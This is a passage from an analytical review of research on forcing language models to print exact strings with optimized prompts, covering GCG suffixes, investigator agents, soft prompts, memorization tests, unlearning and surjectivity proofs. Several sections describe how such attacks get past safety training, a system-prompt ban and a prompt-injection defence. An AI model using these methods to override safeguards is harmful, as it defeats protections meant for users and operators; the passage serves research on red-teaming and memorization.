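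The exact match rates may be slightly too high if they include near misses. In two examples that the paper lists as successful, LLaMA-2-7B did not output the exact target. It added "any" to "Let me know if you have questions" in one and left out the word "competitive" from a description of a Ukrainian rower in the other.

### Random digits and random tokens

Cherepanova and Zou also ran GCG on strings of random tokens and forced fewer than 3 per cent of them. That figure is the share of targets for which the search succeeded. In the digits experiment, where a random row came out every time, the 100 per cent is the share of answers to one prompt. The two results are compatible because a search can fail on nearly all targets and still find a prompt that works almost every time it is run.

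The targets also differ greatly in difficulty. LLaMA-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so once a suffix has made it start a number, each position has ten plausible continuations. If the model gave all ten equal probability, the loss would be 2.3 per digit, or 44 for nineteen digits. For random tokens, equal probability over the whole vocabulary gives a loss of 10.4 per token, or 197 for nineteen. The search has to remove all of that loss, and a general instruction such as "write a number" doesn't help when the tokens are unrelated.

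The digits experiment also used 256 free tokens instead of 20, and up to six times as many evaluations of the loss. Either advantage could account for much of the gap.

The difference in metrics explains very little. Substring overlap is more lenient than exact match because it credits partial success. A row with its last digit wrong would score about 95 per cent on overlap and zero on exact match. But Geiping and colleagues sampled their answers, which is stricter than checking a single answer at temperature 0. A score of 100 per cent over 50 samples would almost certainly be an exact match at temperature 0 too.

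The 3 per cent figure measures what GCG could find with 20 tokens, and is little evidence of how many random strings are reachable. In the random-string tests in *Claudini*, which used even shorter prompts, the best agent-designed optimizer reached an average loss of 0.27 per token on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 7.62 for GCG. A loss of 0.27 gives a typical target token a probability of 76 per cent. The loss varied between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the model would probably print some of these strings in full and miss others. *Claudini* gives no exact match rate for them.

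### Why harmful sentences were easier to force

Cherepanova and Zou found that every model was easiest to force into writing the harmful sentences. This is surprising, since developers train chat models specifically not to write such text. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that alignment training doesn't carry over to gibberish prompts, which look nothing like the prompts used in training.

Another possible explanation in their own data is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. The harmful sentences and the Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity of the four sources. The emails and news titles had higher perplexity, and the search forced fewer of them. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored Vicuna model write the harmful sentences. Because that model is a close relative of the tested models, its text was likely to have low perplexity for them, whatever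 its content.

However, the evidence that high-perplexity targets are harder to force is limited. The trend comes from the averages of four sources, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual sentences. Random strings have very high perplexity and were almost never forced, but they differ from ordinary sentences in other ways too. Target length could also matter, since shorter targets are easier to force and Cherepanova and Zou didn't match the four sources for length.

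A comparison with plain requests gives more direct evidence about alignment. Cherepanova and Zou asked the models to repeat each target, in a prompt that began "Repeat this sentence", and measured the target's average loss per token. They then measured the same loss after the gibberish prompts. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Prompt | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
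| Plain request | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Gibberish | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |

The harmful sentences were the least likely of the four after a plain request, as expected from a model trained to refuse, but the most likely after gibberish. The 13B version of LLaMA-2 shows the same reversal. Low perplexity alone can't explain it, because both rows use the same sentences with different prompts. The numbers for plain requests probably depend heavily on the first few tokens, which determine whether the model starts the sentence, adds a polite introduction or refuses. But alignment training teaches models to refuse, so a measure of refusal is relevant here.

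Comparing LLaMA-2 with Vicuna also shows no sign that safety training protects against harmful strings in particular. Meta tuned LLaMA-2 extensively for safety, while Vicuna's training on conversations shared by users aimed more at helpfulness. If LLaMA-2's safety training gave it special protection against harmful strings, even after gibberish, the gap between the two models should be larger for harmful strings than for harmless ones. But the search forced 26 percentage points fewer harmful strings from LLaMA-2-7B than from Vicuna-7B, and also 26 points fewer Wikipedia sentences. For the 13B models, the gap was 35 points on harmful strings and 41 on Wikipedia sentences. The comparison is rough because the two families also have different base models.

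The two explanations are compatible. If alignment has little effect after gibberish, that explains why harmful sentences were not harder to force than harmless ones, and low perplexity might explain why they were easier. A cleaner test would compare success rates for harmful and harmless sentences matched for length and perplexity. Without that test, the results support the claim that alignment adds little protection against this attack on these models, but not that harmful text is easier to force because it is harmful.

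### Newer models

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues ran the largest test of exact strings on models newer than LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, which date from 2023, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025). They trained a language model, the investigator, to read a target and write a prompt for it, instead of running a new search for each target. The investigator first learned from real conversations to guess the prompt that led to a given answer, and was then rewarded for prompts that made the target more probable. Its prompts are in more or less ordinary language and have at most 128 tokens.

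Li and colleagues tested 574 harmful strings from AdvBench. For each string, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the researchers kept the one that made the string most likely. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1 8B, a model from 2024, printed 98.8 per cent of the strings exactly. The researchers then tried prompts made for that model on others. The rate was 75.8 per cent on the larger Llama-3.3 70B, about 10 per cent on GPT-4o and 11.9 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody had optimized the prompts for the closed models, so the low rates don't show that their outputs are harder to force.

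Copying may account for much of the 98.8 per cent. The investigator often learned to put the whole target in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, which the test allowed. When the target is a sentence the model is supposed to refuse to write, such a success is still evidence about its safety training, but it is weak evidence of control over arbitrary output. Li and colleagues also trained investigators with a penalty for reusing earlier strategies, and these still forced more than 95 per cent of the harmful strings. Some of their strategies supply a context from which the target follows naturally. For example, a prompt can give the first half of the sentence to get "over the lazy dog". That approach needs a target with a natural beginning, which random digits lack, and the experiments included no random strings.

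Tests on models from 2025 have used very short or very specialised targets. *Claudini* reports a test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in the documents it reads. The user gave the model one of 50 harmless tasks, and the document contained a 20-token suffix meant to make it answer "Hacked" instead. The best optimizers designed by AI agents succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier method after tuning. On the 8B version, the best rate was 92 per cent. Exact output can therefore still be forced from a model whose training was meant to prevent it, but a single word is a much easier target than a sentence.

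Most other recent work doesn't count exact matches. Ben-Tov and Sharif's loss rankings, for instance, don't show how many target replies a model would have printed word for word. Jailbreak papers usually report only whether an answer complies with the request.

No published study appears to have tested gibberish prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026 by counting exact matches across hundreds of arbitrary sentences, as Cherepanova and Zou did. The new optimizers also seem to have no published exact match rate for random strings, although the losses in *Claudini* suggest that it would be well above 3 per cent on some models. Outside researchers don't have the weights they would need to run a GCG search on the strongest closed models. Another gap is models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a search has to control that reasoning or make the model skip it before the target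 can appear. *Claudini* attacked one such model, a safety classifier from OpenAI, but the target was a fixed verdict rather than a string of the attacker's choice.

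## How long a prompt a given string needs

Most success rates for whole sentences come from prompts of 20 tokens, a length the researchers fixed in advance. A search that fails with 20 tokens might succeed with 30. If a long enough prompt can force almost any text, getting a model to print a page of a novel with such a prompt does not show that the model has stored the novel.

### A limit from counting

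Some strings have no short prompt, however good the search. Under greedy decoding in a fixed context, each prompt has exactly one output. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|ⁿ prompts of n tokens, so these prompts have at most |V|ⁿ different outputs between them. There are |V|ᵐ strings of m tokens. The share of those strings that n-token prompts can reach is therefore at most

|V|ⁿ / |V|ᵐ = |V|ⁿ⁻ᵐ

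LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so prompts one token shorter than their targets can reach at most one target string in 32,000, and prompts two tokens shorter can reach at most one in a billion.

Looser rules hardly change the limit. With sampling instead of greedy decoding, a prompt can give a probability above one half to only one string of a given length, so the same count applies. Many experiments accept any answer that contains the target. An answer of 4,000 tokens has at most 4,000 places where the target could start, which raises the limit by less than one extra prompt token would.

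The prompt and target in the digits test use different sets of symbols, but measuring both in bits makes them comparable. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so nineteen random digits carry about 63 bits. Each suffix token came from a set of 25,420 and carries at most 14.6 bits. Four tokens carry at most 58.5 bits, enough to specify only about 4 per cent of all nineteen-digit strings. The other 96 per cent have no four-token suffix in that context, and no search method can find one. Five tokens can carry 73 bits, so this counting argument no longer rules out any string. Geiping and colleagues used 256 tokens, which can carry about 3,700 bits, or about 59 for every bit in the target.

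Five tokens may still not be enough. Five-token suffixes outnumber nineteen-digit strings by about a thousand to one, but a great many of them produce much the same output. Cherepanova and Zou observe that chat models typically respond to a random string of tokens by saying that it makes no sense.

There are few short prompts, so only a tiny fraction of strings can have one, but the limit doesn't determine which strings those are. A model may well print nineteen sevens in a row, one of the 10¹⁹ possible strings, after a very short request. Strings that follow a simple rule are more likely to have short prompts, and so are strings that appeared many times in the model's training data.

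### Measured lengths

Geiping and colleagues repeated the digits test with many combinations of suffix and target length. Longer targets needed longer suffixes, roughly in proportion. However, the researchers suspect that doubling the target's length may more than double the length of the suffix needed. If so, the longest text that could be forced would be much shorter than the context window. They present this tentatively, because the random choices in the search made the results noisy and a better optimizer could change the relationship.

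Very short targets need few prompt tokens. In the same paper, prompts of 8 or 16 tokens made several chat models, including LLaMA-2-7b-chat, print a two-word insult in every sampled answer. Many of those prompts contained pieces of the insult.

For ordinary sentences, Cherepanova and Zou found that their search succeeded less often as the target got longer. With targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded on 91 per cent with Vicuna-7B and 71 per cent with LLaMA-2-7B. With targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20 per cent for Vicuna-7B and below 10 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B.

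The decline is steeper than would be expected just from long targets having more tokens to get wrong. If each target token had the same chance of failure and the long targets were four times as long as the short ones, Vicuna's success rate would fall from 91 per cent to 69 per cent and LLaMA-2's from 71 per cent to 25 per cent. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the gibberish mainly influences the first few tokens, because each later token also depends on the text the model has already written. The comparison is imperfect, as long and short targets may differ in other ways, such as which of the four sources they came from.

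Longer prompts helped on news titles as well as on Wikipedia sentences. LLaMA-2-7B's success rate on news titles rose from 29 to 47 per cent when the prompt had 30 tokens instead of 20. The search method mattered about as much. When Cherepanova and Zou used the older AutoPrompt on the Wikipedia sentences with 20 tokens, 15 per cent succeeded, compared with 40 per cent for GCG.

The counting limit can't explain the failures on long sentences. Ordinary text is fairly predictable, so a sentence carries much less information than the same number of random tokens. In another of their experiments, on statements about Harry Potter, LLaMA-2-7B had an average loss of 3.19 per token before any search, or 4.6 bits. At that rate a 22-token sentence holds about 101 bits, well below the 299 bits that a 20-token prompt can carry.

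### Forcing a single token

*What's the Magic Word?* studies the smallest possible target, one token. It borrows its terms from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with how far an input can steer a system. The data are pairs, each made of a text x₀ and a token y that the model should write next. Let Rₖ(x₀) be the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can produce when they stand in front of x₀. The model is k-ε controllable on these data if

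Pr[ y ∉ Rₖ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

In words, for a pair drawn at random, the chance that no prompt of k tokens or fewer works is at most ε.

The experiments used three models from 2023 and passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For each pair, the program first looked for a prompt of one token, then two, then three. It built these prompts backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary as the new first token and keeping the best. If that failed, it ran GCG with 4, 6, 8 and then 10 tokens, stopping at the first success.

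When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, the search found a prompt of at most 10 tokens for 97.2 per cent of pairs on Falcon-7b, 98.6 per cent on Llama-7b and 97.0 per cent on Falcon-40b. This was an easy test, because many of these targets must have been likely before any prompt was added. In the next test, the targets were the 75 tokens that the model rated most probable after each passage, and at least 85 per cent of them were reachable on every model. In the hardest test, the targets were drawn uniformly from the model's whole ranking, so most were very unlikely continuations. This test was run only on Falcon-7b, with 616 pairs, and the search succeeded on 46 per cent of them.

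A token's original probability poorly predicted how long a prompt it needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, while for some originally more probable tokens, the search still failed with ten. In the test with real next tokens, each additional prompt token removed roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures. *What's the Magic Word?* leaves open whether this pattern continues with longer prompts or longer targets.

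### Why a failed search proves little

GCG found ten-token prompts for 46 per cent of Falcon-7b's vocabulary, which is a lower bound on the reachable share, as *What's the Magic Word?* acknowledges. The other 54 per cent may still be reachable. There are about 10⁴⁸ such prompts and only some 65,000 possible targets, so a shortage of prompts doesn't explain the failures. At each prompt length, GCG ran for only 34 steps with 768 candidates per step, or about 26,000 evaluations of the loss, a tenth of the number Cherepanova and Zou used for each target.

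A failed search proves that no prompt exists only if it tried every possible prompt, which is practical only for one-token prompts. The backward search does try all of these, which takes about 65,000 runs of Falcon-7b for each pair. Two-token prompts would take more than four billion runs. For longer prompts, proving that an output is unreachable requires a mathematical argument, either by counting or from a result such as the same paper's theorem about a single attention layer. Every measured prompt length is therefore an upper bound on the shortest length that works.

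Copying gives another upper bound. If a model reliably repeats whatever a user asks it to repeat, then every string of m tokens has a prompt of m + c tokens, where c is the length of the request. By a counting argument, almost all random strings need at least m tokens, so for such a model a typical random string needs a prompt about as long as itself. The copying trick in *Claudini* suggests that c can be small. With only five more tokens than the target, it reduced the total loss on Qwen-2.5-7B to about 0.4, low enough for greedy decoding to print a typical target in full.

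Any faster-than-proportional growth in prompt length can then only be a property of the prompts that a search finds, at least in models that copy well. The argument doesn't apply directly to LLaMA-2, which refused a polite request to repeat digits, though a less obvious wording might work.

### What a single vector can hold

Soft prompts, which are freely chosen input vectors, show how much of the difficulty comes from having to use real tokens. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector can carry 32,768 bits, while a token chosen from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17. A single vector could therefore determine up to 1,931 tokens of arbitrary output, according to the counting argument.

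Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of this capacity an attacker can use. He chose random target tokens and used gradient descent to adjust the vectors at the start of the input. The longest target he could force in half of all attempts grew in proportion to the number of vectors he adjusted. In the Pythia family of open models, one vector controlled between 24 and 128 tokens. When the same vectors had to force a different target in each of n contexts, the maximum length fell by a factor of n, as expected if the vectors carry a fixed amount of information.

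In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran similar searches on newer models and on real text. They used passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The table shows how many tokens one vector could determine.

| Model | Random tokens (Fort) | Random words (Kuratov and colleagues) | Book text (Kuratov and colleagues) |
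|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 316 | 512 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 460 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 792 | 1,568 |

The two papers define success differently. Kuratov and colleagues required 99 per cent of tokens to be right, which permits 15 errors in 1,568, and they gave the model the correct preceding text at every position. When a model continues from its own output instead, an early error can cause more errors later. Even so, the two papers' results for random text are close on the two larger Pythia models.

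The more predictable a text is, the more of it fits into a vector. For each model, Kuratov and colleagues found a roughly fixed number of bits that one vector could supply, about 4,900 for Llama-3.1-8B on book text. The vector reproduced a text if the model's total loss on it, measured in bits, was below that figure, and otherwise reduced the loss by about that amount. A vector can therefore hold more book text than random words, because the model can predict much of the book text unaided. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 were enough for 7,168 tokens on Llama-3.2-1B.

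Both papers find that models use only a small part of a vector's nominal capacity. Fort calculates that an attacker must control 15 to 25 bits of a Pythia model's input for each bit of output. Kuratov and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.2-1B give a ratio of about 15.

Fort also tried real tokens, on the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters). To succeed in half of all attempts, he needed 11.7 prompt tokens to force one random token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. The last two results work out to about eight prompt tokens per output token, while a counting argument requires only one. But his search was weak, because it chose the best token for each position in a single pass and never revised earlier choices. The 15-token suffixes in *Claudini* came close to forcing ten random tokens on a much larger model, so the eight-to-one ratio does not hold in general.

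In Fort's experiment, real tokens needed about 8 bits of input per bit of output, while vectors needed 22 on the same model. Soft prompts are still powerful because each vector carries far more bits than a token. Fort concludes that reading input as tokens is a strong defence. Some systems lack this protection because they convert images or retrieved documents into vectors and insert them among the text.

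His measurements are also relevant to why long targets are hard. On the 70-million-parameter model, a vector controlled as many tokens with 100 random tokens between it and the target as with none. With about 2,000 in between, it still controlled eight tokens. Distance alone therefore doesn't stop an input from determining the output, although gibberish made of real tokens may lose its influence over a shorter distance.

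### Short prompts as evidence of memorization

The scarcity of short prompts has a use. The output of greedy decoding depends only on the prompt and the model, so if a prompt is too short to contain the information in a long output, the rest must come from the model's weights. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turn this into a test of whether a model has memorized a text. For a model M and a string y, they define the adversarial compression ratio as

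ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt after which the model outputs exactly y, and the bars stand for length in tokens. A string from the training data counts as memorized if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1 in their experiments. A prompt that contains the whole string and asks the model to repeat it is always longer than the string, so copying can't pass the test.

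Nobody can compute x* exactly, so Schwarzschild and colleagues approximate it with repeated GCG searches. The first search uses a five-token prompt and 200 steps. If a search succeeds, the next one uses a prompt one token shorter, and if it fails, the next one uses a prompt five tokens longer and is allowed more steps.

A search for prompts shorter than their target string was tested on Pythia-1.4B with four kinds of text. It found none for 100 strings of random tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model's training. It found shorter prompts for almost half of the famous quotations and for a smaller share of sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data. The Wikipedia sentences that had a shorter prompt tended to be stock phrases that appear many times on the internet.

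The random strings were a very weak test. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. At most about one random string in 50,000 can therefore have a prompt shorter than itself, and a sample of 100 was almost certain to contain none.

The news sentences are more informative, because counting doesn't determine whether they have short prompts. If they carry 4.6 bits per token, as the Harry Potter statements do for LLaMA-2, a 20-token sentence holds 92 bits, which six of Pythia's tokens could carry. A perfect search might therefore find short prompts for sentences the model has never seen, because English is predictable. With a threshold of 1, the test depends partly on GCG being too weak to find these prompts, and better optimizers may require a higher threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention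 alternatives, such as the compression achieved on the same text by a program like gzip, or by another language model known never to have seen it.

A high ratio can also arise without memorization when a text follows a rule. For example, a request to count from 1 to 1,000 is far shorter than the answer. The paper sets such cases aside because its main concern is creative work. A low ratio doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized a text, either. The search finds only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

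If an optimizer chose a prompt to produce a target string, and the prompt is at least as long as the target, the result does not show that the model memorized the target, because the prompt could have supplied all the information. Soft prompts are even weaker evidence of memorization. Kuratov and colleagues found that a model could reproduce new fan fiction from a single vector as well as it could reproduce books that were probably in its training data.

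### Has the model forgotten Harry Potter?

Unlearning methods retrain a model so that it no longer produces certain content. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou tested the result by searching for 20-token gibberish prompts that would make the model output each of 60 short texts about the series. They succeeded for 36 per cent of the texts, compared with 66 per cent on the original model. They conclude that unlearning makes the content considerably harder to produce but does not prevent it.

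That is right about the output, but the 36 per cent doesn't show that the model still retains knowledge of the books. Most of the targets are single short sentences, at most a little longer than the prompts, so few of the successes would pass the compression test. Some targets also contradict the books. One gives Hermione a white cat named Snowy instead of the ginger Crookshanks, and another says that Harry's wand is made of oak instead of holly. If the search forced the model to output such a sentence, the sentence can hardly have come from knowledge of the books.

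The drop of 30 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it is unclear what it shows. Retraining raised the average loss on the texts from 3.19 to 4.28 per token before any search. That makes a 15-token sentence about 12 million times less likely, so the search has to raise its probability by that much more. This would happen whether retraining had erased the facts or only made the model less likely to write about them. Running the search on unrelated sentences would show how much of the drop was specific to Harry Potter.

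Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the same unlearning method in ways that distinguish a little better between what the model knows and what a prompt can force it to say. After unlearning, correct answers to questions about the books were less likely than before but still clearly more likely than wrong answers. The model also answered correctly when the questions were in Russian. In another test, the search optimized the prompt only for an affirmative opening, with no information about the answer. The correct answer followed in 57 per cent of cases before unlearning and 50 per cent after. The share of correct answers that could be produced by a prompt shorter than the answer was also nearly unchanged. These results are good evidence that much of the content was still in the weights.

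They also fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so it had only one possible source for the facts. They then trained it to forget 5 per cent of the questions and answers. After 16 steps of unlearning, it could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly. But prompts shorter than the answers could still elicit a considerable share of them, so anyone relying on an ordinary completion test would have concluded too early that the facts were gone.

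A system prompt can hide stored text even more easily. Schwarzschild and colleagues found two tokens that, added to a request for a famous quote, made LLaMA-2-7b-chat print a particular sixteen-word quotation. A system prompt forbidding famous quotes stopped this, but a new search found another suffix of about the same length that worked despite the ban. This was expected, since the system prompt had not changed the weights.

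### Disputes over copied text

Whether a model has stored a text has become a legal question. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and plaintiffs in such cases may want to show a court a model reproducing their work. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe views of copyright infringement that range from counting any training on a protected work to counting only word-for-word reproduction. They offer the compression ratio as a tool for regulators and courts but do not settle what threshold to use.

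How strongly a reproduced passage suggests that a model memorized it depends on how the prompt was found and how long it is. Geiping and colleagues used a long gibberish message to get LLaMA-2 to print at least a large part of the abstract of their own paper. They wrote that abstract in 2024, after Meta had released the model, so it can't have been in the training data. A plaintiff who obtained a page of a novel in the same way would have shown only that searching for such a prompt works. If a ten-token prompt produced the same page, the model would almost certainly have memorized it, unless the page were unusually predictable.

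A long prompt can still be good evidence of memorization if nobody optimized it to produce the passage. The usual completion test gives a model the opening of a text and checks whether it continues word for word. The opening may be as long as the continuation, but nobody chose it for its effect on the model, so it doesn't contain a hidden copy of the continuation. Reporting the best of many prompts weakens the evidence only slightly, because choosing among a million prompts adds at most 20 bits of information about the target, little more than one token can carry.

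Running the same procedure on comparable text that the model can't have seen would help show whether a short prompt indicates a stored copy. If prompts just as short work for recent pages by the same author, the short prompt for the disputed page reflects the author's predictable style or the strength of the search rather than memorization.

Even a convincing ratio doesn't show where the model got the text. The quotations that Pythia-1.4B had memorized appear many times in its training data. A model may likewise have learned a well-known passage of a novel from reviews and collections of quotations, without the novel itself being in its training set.

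## Why an input exists for nearly every output

Language models can copy text, which is the simplest reason to expect that almost any string has a prompt that produces it. A model that reliably repeats one text on request should also repeat others, including numbers, web addresses, paragraphs and rows of random tokens.

Copying errors weaken this argument a little. A model that copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999 will copy about 90 per cent of thousand-token strings without a mistake. Rewording the prompt may work for some of the others.

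Safety training can make a model refuse to repeat a string, as LLaMA-2 did with the digits, without removing its ability to do so. Models need to copy text when they quote a contract, correct a paragraph or change one line of a program, so training the ability away would make them worse at much of their ordinary work. As long as a model can still copy text, some prompt other than the plain request may make it do so. The behavior of these models suggests this but does not prove it.

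Jiang and Haghtalab point out that an attacker who makes a model repeat a text must already know the text in detail. Such an attack therefore can't extract a secret from the model.

### Surjective for almost all weights

A stronger guarantee would follow from a network's architecture and hold whatever the network had learned. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, but that is not enough. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4 after every prompt, sampling can produce either answer, but no prompt can make greedy decoding produce "no".

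Jiang and Haghtalab treat a network as a fixed function from input vectors to output vectors and study whether it is surjective, meaning that every output vector is produced by some input. Some layers are surjective except at special weights. For example, an attention layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers called the value matrix, and if that matrix contains only zeros, the layer outputs zero for every input. Such weights have measure zero, which means they fill no volume in the space of all possible weights, just as a line fills no area in a plane. An architecture is "almost always surjective" if, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, the network can produce every output outside a set of measure zero.

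The definition is useful if training never produces the exceptional weights. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that training is random enough that its result resembles a draw from a continuous distribution, which has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero. One objection is that training tends to push weight matrices towards simpler, low-rank forms, which are exceptional in this sense. They reply that real matrices only come close to such forms. Every output direction then remains available, although some may require very large or unusual inputs.

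### From one number to many

For the layers of a standard transformer, every output has an input that produces it, and an example with a single number shows why. Suppose the function is g(x) = x + 5 sin x and the target is 100. At x = 94 the function is at most 99, and at x = 106 it is at least 101. Because g is continuous, it must equal 100 somewhere in between. The same reasoning works for every target and for any bounded continuous function in place of 5 sin x, because x ranges from −∞ to +∞ and a bounded term can shift the sum by only a limited amount. The argument can fail if the added term is unbounded. Adding −x, for example, makes the sum zero for every x.

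Layers in modern transformers have the same form:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Here x is a vector, and f is either attention or a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Adding x back at the end is called a residual connection. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, rescales the result to a fixed length and applies a learned scale and shift. Before the learned step, it turns both (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Engineers call this arrangement pre-layer normalization because LN comes before f. However long x is, f only receives vectors of limited length, so the correction it adds to x has some maximum length M.

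In many dimensions, a path can go around a point without touching it, so the argument about gaps no longer works. Jiang and Haghtalab instead use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous function that maps a ball into itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself. For a target y, they define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Every value of F has length at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of that radius into itself and has a fixed point x*. Then x* = y − f(LN(x*)), so g(x*) = x* + f(LN(x*)) = y.

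Another proof uses Brouwer degree, which counts the inputs that produce a target, each with a sign. In one dimension, each point where the graph crosses the target's height counts as +1 if the graph is rising and −1 if it is falling. The graph of x + 5 sin x may cross the height 100 several times, but it starts below and ends above, so the total is 1. Gradually bending the graph can create or remove crossings only in pairs that cancel, unless a crossing leaves through the edge of the region. In higher dimensions, the proof starts with the function x, which produces each target exactly once and so has degree 1, and gradually adds f(LN(x)). Because f(LN(x)) is bounded, it can't move a solution to the edge of a large enough ball. The degree therefore stays at 1, so at least one input produces the target.

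Chaining surjective functions gives another surjective function, so the result extends from single layers to a stack of layers. It holds even for a useless network whose weights are all zero. Each layer then passes its input on unchanged, so the network can produce any output if given that output as its input. Jiang and Haghtalab accept this consequence because they want to separate what an attacker can elicit from what a model is capable of.

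Without the residual connection and normalization, the guarantee no longer holds. Softmax attention alone is provably not almost always surjective. For a set of weights with positive volume, lengthening an input vector reduces the attention it receives, so when the first output vector is short, the second can't be very long. Plain two-layer MLPs can fail too. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if all the weights leading to one output entry are positive, that entry never falls below a fixed value. GeLU, a smoother alternative, has the same problem because it dips only slightly below zero. These failures are too common to dismiss as exceptions, though the results don't show that every such layer fails.

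The result is stronger for linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that its simplest form, Retention, is almost always surjective on its own. In one dimension it behaves like ax + bx³, which takes every value whenever b is not zero.

### Free vectors are not prompts

The theorem for transformers assumes that the input is a sequence of n vectors and that the attacker can set each one to any values, which no chatbot user can do. The output is the n vectors that the last layer produces at the same positions. Jiang and Haghtalab state that the theorem does not directly apply to attacks like GCG, which have to use real tokens and let the model generate the answer.

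They tested this on GPT-2, a model from 2019, using 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles of 2025 and 25 sequences of up to 50 random words as targets. For each position in turn, they adjusted the input vector by gradient descent until the output there matched the target. This worked for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token. But the method gives the attacker a lot of freedom, because it uses a new vector for every token of the target, whereas Kuratov and colleagues used a single vector to determine hundreds of tokens.

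The existence argument also relies on something close to copying the input to the output. To make a token rank first, Jiang and Haghtalab choose a very long output vector that points in the direction the output layer associates with that token. The layers add only bounded corrections, so the input that produces this output is almost the same vector. The attacker in effect inserts the token's direction at the input, and the residual connections carry it to the output.

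Most GPT-style models normalize the vector once more before the output layer. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that normalization bounds the vector entering the softmax, so the attacker can't push a token's probability arbitrarily close to 1 by making the vector longer. This limit seems to matter little in practice, since the digits suffix worked in every sampled answer.

A larger difference is that a chat model reads its own output. The attacker chooses the prompt, and everything after it comes from the model. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a simplified version of this process, in which the network receives its last output vector b₁ as the next input. The following output b₂ is then b₁ plus a bounded correction, so

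‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C

for some constant C that depends on the weights. No prompt of any length can produce two vectors that are farther apart. They call this limitation "arguably reassuring", but it gives little reassurance about text. Real software picks a token and feeds that token's embedding back, not the output vector. An attacker also has no need for two distant vectors, only for vectors that make the right tokens rank first. The theorem does not identify any text that a model cannot write.

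Text prompts also differ from vectors in a more basic way, which *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls a "discrete bottleneck". All text prompts can be listed one after another, and so can all the outputs they produce. No list can include every vector, so text prompts can't produce every output vector. But all texts can be listed too, so this argument leaves open whether every text has a prompt that produces it.

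The model outputs a given token if its final vector falls anywhere in the region where that token ranks first. Surjectivity guarantees that some input vectors produce a final vector in that region, but not that any of them correspond to a sequence of real tokens. LLaMA-2-7B's 32,000 token embeddings are isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the theorem doesn't depend on their positions.

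The theorem applies more directly to machines with continuous inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab show that for image generators that start from random noise and then follow a deterministic procedure, almost every image has some starting noise that produces it. They prove a similar result for a type of robot controller that receives a new observation as input before each action. They consider robots the more serious case, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause damage. However, a camera delivers pixel values within a fixed range, and the inputs that the theorem guarantees exist may fall outside that range.

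### Bringing out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove an existence result for prompts made of ordinary text. The result applies to kinds of behaviour, such as hostility to immigrants, rather than exact strings. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and measure a model's behaviour by the average score of the next sentence it writes.

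They assume that the model is a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the share of the bad component before any prompt. One way to picture this is that the training data came from many kinds of writers, some of them unpleasant, and that alignment made the unpleasant ones rare. A prompt s changes the shares according to Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after s = [α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

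If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce s, the odds shift towards the bad component, and the model continues as that component would.

The proof requires the two components to be β-distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already written, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give to its next sentence must average more than β. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by a factor of typically at least e^β. P₋ must also stay bad after every prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, a prompt of

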